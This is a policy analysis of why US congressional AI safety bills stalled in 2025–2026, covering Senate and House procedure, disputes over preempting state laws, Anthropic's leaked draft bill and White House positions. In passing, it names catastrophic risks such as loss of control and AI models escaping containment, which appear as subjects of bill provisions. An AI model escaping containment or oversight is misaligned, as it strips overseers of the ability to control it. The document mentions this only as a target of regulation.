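### The blocked AI Safety Board bill

On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Cruz blocked the request by objecting. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main terms:

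- The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers.
- Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said the bill was pared down as far as possible and that every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, argued that companies heading for record stock market listings could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Andy Kim of New Jersey, another Democrat, also spoke in favor of the bill.

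Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which Warner's bill evidently did not do to his satisfaction. He also cited competition with China and said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

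The last of these reasons is partly fair. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and no committee had examined it. Few senators with doubts about a new regulator's powers would let a bill creating it pass without a debate or a vote, and Warner probably expected the objection. Senators often make such requests to put an opponent on record. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of his less disputed bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate this way.

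But Cruz's complaint about haste is weak, because he decided whether the committee would hold hearings. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had reached his committee exactly one year earlier, which gave him plenty of time to examine a mandatory testing program in public, with witnesses from both sides.

Cruz's other reasons are harder to dismiss, and they also apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which gives broad powers to a federal department and contains nothing on state laws. A chairman who opposed such powers and insisted that the bill address state laws would have rejected it however long the committee had studied it. This suggests that Cruz used his procedural power to defend a position on what the law should contain, rather than to refuse any action on catastrophic risk, so a compromise on that position might have changed his vote.

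Warner's bill is also imperfect evidence about the bipartisan bills. Roll Call describes it as backed by Democrats, so Cruz was not blocking a text that his own party had helped to write. The next day, September 30, he blocked a bill by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz and Blackburn had long argued over AI regulation. Her bill did not address mass casualties or loss of control, so Cruz's resistance seems to have extended to AI regulation more generally.

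Cruz did not need his chairmanship to make either objection. If he had stayed silent, another Republican could have objected. There is no way to know whether one would have, but to avoid an objection, all 52 of his Republican colleagues would have had to stay silent too.

### What the House committees worked on

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Energy and Commerce handles most regulation of interstate business, including the bill's duties on AI companies. Science, Space, and Technology oversees federal research and the standards agency that houses CAISI. When the Speaker refers a bill to more than one committee, each considers only the provisions within its own authority, and the Speaker can set a deadline for the committees other than the main one. Brian Babin's Science Committee could therefore do little to advance the bill's central duties without Guthrie's Energy and Commerce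 Committee.

Science was the more active of the two on AI. Saxena's count of 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer probably includes the ten that the committee approved on June 25. Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) and the House Science Committee Republicans between them name all ten:

| Subject | Bills approved on June 25, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research, education and workforce | CREATE AI Act; NSF AI Education Act; LIFT AI Act; Workforce for AI Trust Act |
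| Data and documentation | AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act; READ AI Models Act |
| Deceptive content | Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act |
| Energy use | Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act |
| Security | AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act; AI Security and Innovation Act |

The AI Security and Innovation Act comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It appears to be the bill on the federal AI security center that the committee advanced, according to Roll Call (2026). Jay Obernolte, who also leads the FRONTIER Act, offered a full replacement text. The committee adopted it by voice vote, along with amendments from Democrats Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*). The ten-bill package also included provisions by Foushee on frontier AI safety and independent testing, according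 to her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026).

The Science Committee could strengthen a federal testing office, but it has little authority to make companies submit their models. Obernolte kept his rules for frontier developers in the separate draft with Lori Trahan, which would also override many state laws. So the committee approved a testing office that both parties could accept and did not take up the disputed question of what companies must do at its markup.

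Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had voted down some of her party's priorities and kept others from being considered. Her office cited data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI as examples. If Republicans had blocked a major amendment on catastrophic risk, she would probably have mentioned it. She also hoped the House would pass all ten bills before the end of the Congress.

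Energy and Commerce had more power over the FRONTIER Act and spent no time on it, but Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill three days after the committee marked up 29 others on July 20. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) lists those bills, starting with the Ratepayer Protection Act and others on the electricity grid. Legis1 describes the session as months of subcommittee work packed into one day of rapid votes, with bipartisan concern about the cost of power for AI data centers.

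Committees did have a few real opportunities to take up the main bills that summer:

| Date in 2026 | Committee and business | Main bill it could have considered |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | House Science: ten AI bills | None; the Obernolte-Trahan text was still a draft |
| July 20 | House Energy and Commerce: 29 bills | None; the FRONTIER Act did not exist yet |
| July 30 | Senate Commerce: hearing on AI and telecommunications | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, pending for ten months |
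| September 1 | House Energy and Commerce, communications subcommittee: six bills | FRONTIER Act, pending for 40 days |

The September session is at most a mild sign of low priority. The subcommittee deals mainly with telecommunications. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 6 Bills, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology* (2026) lists the session's six bills, which included one on AI for secure networks and others on satellites, broadband and foreign robocalls. A bill with three tiers of regulation would rarely be ready for a markup 40 days after its introduction, particularly with August in between.

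House leaders could move quickly when they wanted to, though. The bill on data center costs that the House was preparing to vote on in mid-September probably came from the July 20 batch, so it would have taken about eight weeks to get from markup to the floor. But Guthrie's committee had already been working on that subject for months. It had not done comparable work on catastrophic risk, so the FRONTIER Act would have needed a much earlier start, or much more urgency, to reach the floor before the election.

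### Would Johnson have allowed a vote?

On September 15, Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This was an argument against the FRONTIER Act, which rests on the idea that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Johnson also ruled out a moratorium on AI development, but that objection does not apply to the bill, which allows only emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent danger, not a general moratorium.

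Two weeks later, after a White House meeting where AI executives signed voluntary commitments, Johnson promised to keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to writing legislation. He said Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", and he spoke approvingly of the companies' internal controls.

These statements are the best evidence that congressional leaders were an obstacle in their own right. If Guthrie had approved the FRONTIER Act in September, Johnson would very likely have kept it off the floor, so Guthrie had little reason to spend weeks on a markup. However, there is no public record of Guthrie reasoning this way, and the bill was then only about two months old.

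Democratic leaders did not push hard for the proposal either, at least at first. Boudreaux reported that leaders of both parties responded coolly to the June draft and wanted something more robust. A leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days of its release, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). By September 14, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. The minority leader cannot bring a bill to the floor, but earlier and firmer support would have made it easier for the sponsors to claim a majority.

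In the Senate, too, some supporters accepted a delay. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should come back to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. Otherwise, he thought Congress should take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

### Going around a chairman

Thune could have brought up the Hawley-Blumenthal bill without Cruz's help by placing a new copy on the calendar and moving to debate it. But he had a reason to hold back, because he and Klobuchar had been working on their own AI bill since the previous Congress, when a similar bill of theirs got through committee. In mid-September he still called the new version the "right approach". Cruz was working on it with them, so the people writing it included those who controlled both the markup and the floor. A Senate Commerce Committee hearing record (2026) lists all three as committee members.

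Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the Thune-Cruz bill the most likely to lead to action that year, but its text was still unpublished in mid-September. Waiting for it may have hurt the other proposals more than open opposition did, since a leader who expects to have his own bill has little reason to give a week of floor time to someone else's. The evidence for this is indirect, and neither Thune nor Cruz is on record as refusing to consider the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because theirs was on the way.

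Cruz's public statements suggest that he was negotiating in good faith rather than just running out the clock. They are not conclusive, and the outcome would look much the same from outside either way. In mid-September he said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup. On September 29 he said the markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session because the parties had not agreed, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

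Republicans held 15 of the committee's 28 seats, so they could have approved a bill without that agreement. But a party-line bill would have struggled to reach 60 votes on the Senate floor. Cruz's condition is therefore equally consistent with wanting a law and with being content to let Democrats take the blame if none passed.

Thune wasn't confident, saying he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect the discussions to lead to a vote, given the tight schedule and other priorities. Several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch on September 15 had not covered AI regulation in any depth, despite the alarm that month. John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill-switch bill that left control with the companies, but he considered a broader law impossible before the election and unlikely after it (Everett and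 Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

Sponsors could hardly have avoided Cruz by attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill. While in the minority, he had helped keep the 2024 bills out of such packages. By 2026 he chaired the committee with jurisdiction over the subject, and negotiators usually consult that chair before accepting a provision.

House members have a stronger tool, the discharge petition. If 218 of them sign one, they can force a vote on a bill that has spent at least 30 legislative days in committee, even if the Speaker opposes it. In November 2025, members used one to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. If all 214 House Democrats in spring 2026 and the FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors had signed a petition for the bill, they would have been one signature short.

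In practice, the sponsors would have had to persuade almost every Democrat to sign, including those who disliked the bill's limits on state laws. The three Republicans would also have had to defy their Speaker, a much bigger step than sponsoring a bill. Still, given the numbers, a united Democratic caucus could probably have put real pressure on Johnson. He controlled the floor so effectively partly because his opponents were divided.

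### The test of 2023 and 2024

The previous Congress offers a rough test of what friendlier Senate leaders would have achieved. Schumer, as majority leader, made AI a personal priority and sought Republican support. He organized a series of forums and in May 2024 published a bipartisan roadmap that set a goal of $32 billion a year for AI work outside defense. With Cantwell as chair, the Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Thune-Klobuchar bill, and the VET Act on AI auditing, but none became law.

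Sympathetic leaders got bills out of committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill later stalled, but those bills still didn't become law. They were also easier to pass, because authorizing an institute that industry supported burdens companies far less than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's daily fines of at least $1 million.

The comparison is limited because Republicans also held the House in 2024, so nobody knows what would have happened with allies in charge of both chambers. Models were also much weaker then, and the public was less alarmed about them. Schumer's methods may have caused delays too. Commerce had to reschedule its markup several times. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that doing so much of the work in private meetings was a serious mistake, and say they objected to Schumer at the time. Public hearings would have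 tested the proposals and left a record for later bills to build on, but they probably would not have changed the minds of the few senators who kept the 2024 bills out of the final packages.

Under a different chair in 2025 and 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee would probably have held hearings and perhaps approved a bill. The chance of a law would have risen much less, because the bill would still have needed floor time from Thune, 60 votes in the Senate and Johnson's support in the House.

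### Proposals for a new committee

By the fall of 2026, some Democrats wanted a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the regular committee system. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Schumer to ask for one from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the senator's office, describes a panel with bipartisan leadership and membership that could subpoena witnesses and documents and would recommend legislation. It would cover national security, jobs, elections, children and energy, among other subjects. On September 29, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had also called for a bipartisan select committee, to coordinate AI policy.

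After the election, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates to lead the new Democratic majority, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to consider a select committee. In his letter of November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he blamed the Senate as a whole for acting too slowly and did not single out Cruz or Commerce. He argued that the committee would keep attention on AI and help Democrats become the party that Americans trust on the subject. That purpose is more partisan than Gallego's, and Republicans might be slower to join a panel created for it.

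Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee instead, a type that normally has members from both chambers, and wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI companies, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also promised to move bipartisan bills through the Senate, including legislation to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly in the next Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

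The disagreement over committee structure came too late to have delayed any bill in the 119th Congress. A new panel also might not remove the obstacle that Hawley and Blumenthal met. Gallego's committee would make recommendations, and Hickenlooper's would "complement" the existing committees. Unless the Senate also gave the new panel authority over legislation, a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's would still go to the Commerce Committee.

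Cantwell is in line to chair Commerce in January 2027 if she remains its senior Democrat. She would be much more likely than Cruz to schedule a markup on mandatory testing. But she opposes overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Cruz wants those laws overridden and could still object on the floor.

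## Why did the parties fail to agree on a federal standard and state laws?

The disagreement between Cruz and Cantwell over state laws extended across Congress. Many Republicans and AI companies wanted a federal safety law to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Many Democrats and some Republicans would accept an override only in return for a strong federal law, and others opposed any override.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California can still require a report within 24 hours if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling, which gives developers one deadline for the whole country. Companies like ceilings, while people who want strict regulation ask what the states would lose.

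By mid-2026, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) had passed laws on frontier AI that they stood to lose if a federal standard overrode them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed all three, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them as transparency laws.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concluded from earlier fights over preemption that Congress does not usually override state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. It found that a deal is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule, and before state regulation becomes entrenched.

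By that standard, the summer of 2026 was a good time for a deal. But the three state laws were similar enough that a large company could probably comply with all of them. A federal ceiling was therefore convenient for the industry rather than essential, which may have limited how strict a federal law companies would accept in exchange.

### The 2025 moratorium

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws without offering a federal standard. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Overriding state laws without replacing them was unprecedented, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

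Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill of this type, so Republicans could pass it alone. But its provisions must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore tied the Senate's version to federal broadband funding, so states that kept enforcing AI laws risked losing money. Axios (2025) reported on June 24 that he had also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and that the Senate parliamentarian had approved the new language.

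Little of this fight concerned catastrophic risk. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). None of the three state laws on frontier AI had been enacted yet.

The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the provision's most ardent Republican opponents in the Senate. Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) reported that Hawley threatened to fight it on the floor. In the same article, South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds sympathized with both sides, saying that AI would eventually need a consistent national policy but admitting that Congress had become extremely slow at passing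 anything. CFO Dive reported that seventeen Republican governors also asked Thune and the Speaker to remove the provision.

On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to prove that these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that this type of wording could lead to many lawsuits and so create a different patchwork. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

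Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked the states from acting. So she did not reject an override in principle, but the federal protections she asked for did not address catastrophic risk.

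Blackburn's vote mattered because the Senate was closely divided. If all 47 Democrats and independents backed the amendment, it needed four Republican votes to pass, and four prominent Republicans, including Blackburn, had opposed Cruz on the issue. Without her, the amendment would have had 50 votes, one too few. Once she switched back, Cruz could expect to lose, and other Republicans had little reason to go on record for the losing side.

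On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed an override.

Both sides argued that their preferred outcome would help Congress write a national law. The trade association TechNet thought a pause on state laws would support that work, while Cantwell thought removing the pause provision gave the Senate time to do it. Seventeen months after the provision was removed, there was still no national law. A pause probably would not have worked better, because it would have given companies much of what they wanted before they had to accept any federal rules.

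### The 2025 defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again that November. Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said they were considering adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and on November 18 Trump urged Congress to include one in that bill or pass it separately.

Blocking state AI laws through the defense bill required Democratic votes, because senators can filibuster that bill. But the leaders never publicly proposed a federal safety standard that might have won those votes. Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 36 states and territories wrote to oppose blocking state laws, and so did several Republican governors. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the measure, and the final text, published on December 7, left it out. Four days later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

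Neither attempt to override state laws offered Democrats much in exchange, so neither tested whether the parties would trade an override for a federal standard. Both attempts made that trade harder to reach later. Supporters of state laws had defeated an override twice without conceding anything, so they had reason to think they could do it again. They also had reason to suspect that any federal standard offered in 2026 was mainly a way to get the override.

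### Reactions to the House bills

Obernolte and Trahan were the first in this Congress to propose a detailed trade. The three-year override in their Great American AI Act draft reignited the fight between the states and the Trump administration, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported on June 4, the day of its release. Ten days later, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups alike:

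| Who | Objection |
|---|---|
| Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican in the House | Called a federal override a "non-starter" |
| NetChoice, a technology industry group | The audits and data-sharing duties could expose trade secrets |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Liked the outside audits, but wanted states to keep leading |
| Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies | The draft would replace state floors with a federal ceiling |
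| Public Citizen | Without federal staff to enforce them, the duties would be "just words on paper" |
| Leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions | A "hard no", because it would block responsible state laws |

The industry had wanted an override of state laws for over a year, but when a bill offered one, NetChoice, a leading trade group, attacked the safety duties that came with it. Changing the bill to satisfy NetChoice would have made the override even less acceptable to the other groups, and dropping the override was probably the only change that would have satisfied Roy or the unions.

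The draft offered safety reports, outside audits and fines, and its ban covered state rules on how companies develop models rather than every use of AI. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, went too far when she said it gave away child safety and civil rights laws for nothing in return. But the line between developing a model and using it is blurry. A state law requiring chatbots to refuse certain requests from children might affect how a company trains its model, and companies would have had a reason to argue in court that the ban covered it.

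People also read the draft's effect on state laws differently. The Washington Examiner understood it to leave Illinois's SB 315 and several other state laws in place. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Under the draft, state attorneys general could seek penalties, but the federal government could halt any state's lawsuit by filing its own.

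According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the narrower override in the July FRONTIER Act would still have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. Because the override had no expiry date, the states would have given up less authority than under the June draft, but for longer.

An override of state laws then became harder for supporters of regulation to accept. Hashim noted in October that AI safety had become far more prominent since July, after a summer of incidents involving AI systems and warnings from companies' own employees, and that stronger state laws were imminent. A supporter of regulation who might have given up California's transparency law for the FRONTIER Act in July would, by October, have been giving up whatever California did next. Trahan removed the override from her revised bill in November,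 and as a result the bill did not, for the time being, have Obernolte's name on it.

### The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz talks

In the Senate, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz also wanted their bill to override state laws. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it as early as the following week, and that people following the talks considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to choose meaningful action over a perfect policy.

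The senators described the bill somewhat differently in public. Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz mentioned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Cruz's description, taken literally, leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control. A day later, Gold reported that disagreements over how far the bill should go had returned.

A Senate aide and a lobbyist disclosed the main terms in mid-September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes terms under negotiation that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was meeting this duty. Stan reported that the draft also included the power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

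A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change as models improve. But it is also vague, which makes it hard to trade for an override of state laws. California's law specifies what companies must publish. Nobody could know what a federal duty of care required until the Commerce Department or a court had applied it to real cases, and Democrats would have had to give up the state rules before finding out.

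Thune stayed interested. He had called for a "light touch" on AI in June 2025, but by September 23, 2026, he was saying that the threats were real (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But six days later, Everett and Gold reported that the talks were at a standstill. It was no longer clear that the senators could introduce a bill before the election, let alone get it through committee.

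The talks apparently resumed in October. Around October 23, the Capitol Hill news outlet Punchbowl reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* (2026) summarizes the two points in dispute. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", presumably a continuing power to have models blocked.

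There is no public record that the senators introduced the bill or that Cruz scheduled a markup between the election and December 6.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had its own bill in circulation. Its June policy paper, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework the company proposed, and called for a "surgical" one even then. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim both describe its terms, which differ from those of the July FRONTIER Act in several ways:

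| Question | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a dangerous model? | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Who judges a company's safety work? | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves |
| Can the department set standards for those judges? | Yes | No |
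| What happens to state laws? | Overrides those on frontier AI | Does the same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

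Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he thought it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, because it barred states from acting while giving the federal government only a weak power to do so. A stronger federal power or no bar on the states would have left at least one level of government able to act.

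*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, with objections, a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the override so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts, arguing that a power to halt models is substantial and open to abuse.

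Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. His argument is stronger for emergencies. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if the department already has the evidence, which under this draft might come mainly from an evaluator the company had chosen. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, since a Commerce Secretary could use such a power against a company the president dislikes. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit that risk with short time limits and a hearing instead of a court's prior approval.

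Cimino said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any law that did not constrain state or federal regulation. Anthropic therefore wrote its override partly to win these members' votes, but the override angered safety advocates who would otherwise have supported the bill.

### How much did Anthropic delay a deal?

The Punchbowl report relies on unnamed sources, and people involved in failed negotiations have a motive to blame outsiders. Because Anthropic has no vote in Congress, its objections could have stopped the bill only if at least one of the three senators shared them or wanted the company's support.

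The timing also means that Anthropic's objections explain at most a few weeks of the delay, in October. The senators had been stuck since at least September 29, when Cruz attributed the delay to the lack of bipartisan agreement and did not mention any company. Anthropic's draft was already circulating that month, so it might have contributed to the delay behind the scenes, but the public record doesn't show that. By October, Congress could have done little before the election anyway.

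The substance of the report is plausible, though. Anthropic's reported objection to an injunction power fits the draft it had circulated, which required the department to make its case to a court each time. Its wish for public disclosure fits its long support for transparency laws. The disclosure demand would have added regulation to the bill and the injunction demand would have reduced it, so the two were unlikely to win over the same senators.

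State laws may also have motivated the demand for disclosure. If the senators' bill had overridden California's law without requiring companies to publish similar information, the public would have learned less about AI risks than before. Anthropic had backed the California law, so it could hardly have supported that outcome.

Anthropic later moved toward the critics' position. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on December 7, Beijing time, reported a further post by Amodei. In it, he conceded that Anthropic should not have presented its text in a form that looked like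 a complete bill, and that the text's override was too broad. He now wanted federal law to serve mainly as a floor.

That brought Anthropic's position on state laws close to the SAFE AI Act's, but less than four weeks of the Congress remained. It also moved the company further from Cruz, whose agreement the Senate bill needed.

### Was the override the real obstacle?

The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place, and none had become law by December 6. The first two had been public for only 17 days by then, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. Hardly any bill gets a markup that fast, so we can infer almost nothing from their lack of progress about whether overriding state laws was the real obstacle.

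The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which also lacks an override of state laws, had much more time to advance, but Cruz probably counted the omission against it. Dropping the override replaces opposition from Democrats and safety groups with opposition from Republicans and industry, so it does not settle the dispute.

Whether or not a bill overrode state AI laws, it could fall short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. By a rough count, a bill without an override would have 51 votes if it won all 47 Democrats and independents and the four Republicans who fought the moratorium most openly. Even that is optimistic, because a senator can defend the states' right to regulate AI and still oppose a new federal regulator. A bill with an override could start with most of the 53 Republicans, but it would lose some of those four and would need at least seven Democrats who thought the federal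 standard strong enough.

Not all Republicans insisted on overriding state laws. Maloy supported the SAFE AI Act, and Hawley and Blackburn supported a bill that left state laws alone. None of the three controlled a committee or the floor, but Cruz and Thune did, and their own draft contained an override. The dispute over state laws therefore explains the leaders' behavior better than that of Congress as a whole.

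The dispute over state laws also cannot explain everything that stalled. The AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 caused no comparable fight, yet they had still not reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if Obernolte and Trahan had found an override that everyone could accept, their bill might well have stalled before reaching the floor too.

The Senate talks reportedly broke down over federal power. In September the dispute was about how far that power should go, and in October it was about disclosure and the blocking of models. Those questions are hard to separate from whether the bill overrides state laws. California or New York might be able to make up for a weak federal power to block models, but if the bill overrides their laws, the federal power may be the only such power anyone has. Including the override therefore made every other clause more important, and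 Democrats had to be surer of the federal standard than if the states could still act.

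## How much did White House opposition matter?

Any bipartisan deal would also have needed President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. His administration repeatedly asked Congress to override state AI laws but never asked it to impose binding safety duties on frontier developers. Trump's opposition greatly raised the number of votes a bill needed, but it didn't stop Republican senators from negotiating one. His voluntary agreement with AI companies came too late to explain the first year of delay.

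### What the administration asked of Congress

The administration acknowledged the danger early, warning in its *AI Action Plan* of July 23, 2025 that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks". *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out that section for praise. The plan's goals include investing in biosecurity and keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

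All of this was work for federal agencies. The plan introduced no new laws or mandates, according to the lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the plan also did not explicitly call on Congress to legislate. Two months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill with a testing program that overlapped with parts of the plan but would have required companies to take part.

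Trump signed the second document, an executive order, on December 11, 2025, after Congress had declined to limit state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Trump told two advisers to draft a proposal for Congress to override conflicting state laws. He also wanted the framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but he didn't mention preventing catastrophes.

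The order barred the advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, a state's own use of AI, or most aspects of data centers. The advisers could add other exemptions, but the order itself did not exempt frontier safety laws, so they could propose overriding laws such as California's SB 53.

Trump's order also gave agencies several ways to act against state AI laws without Congress. The Justice Department would sue states, and the Commerce Department would withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws. The Federal Communications Commission would open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules. This was the part of the order closest to the subject of the catastrophic-risk bills, but it did not require the commission to adopt a standard.

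The advisers' proposal appeared on March 20, 2026. It had more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) said the administration wanted to turn them into "legislation that the President can sign". The proposal therefore gave Republican leaders a rough guide to what Trump would accept.

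In its only recommendation that bears directly on catastrophic risk, the White House (2026) said Congress should ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any security concerns in consultation with developers. Congress could have done this by funding staff and equipment, without imposing any duties on companies.

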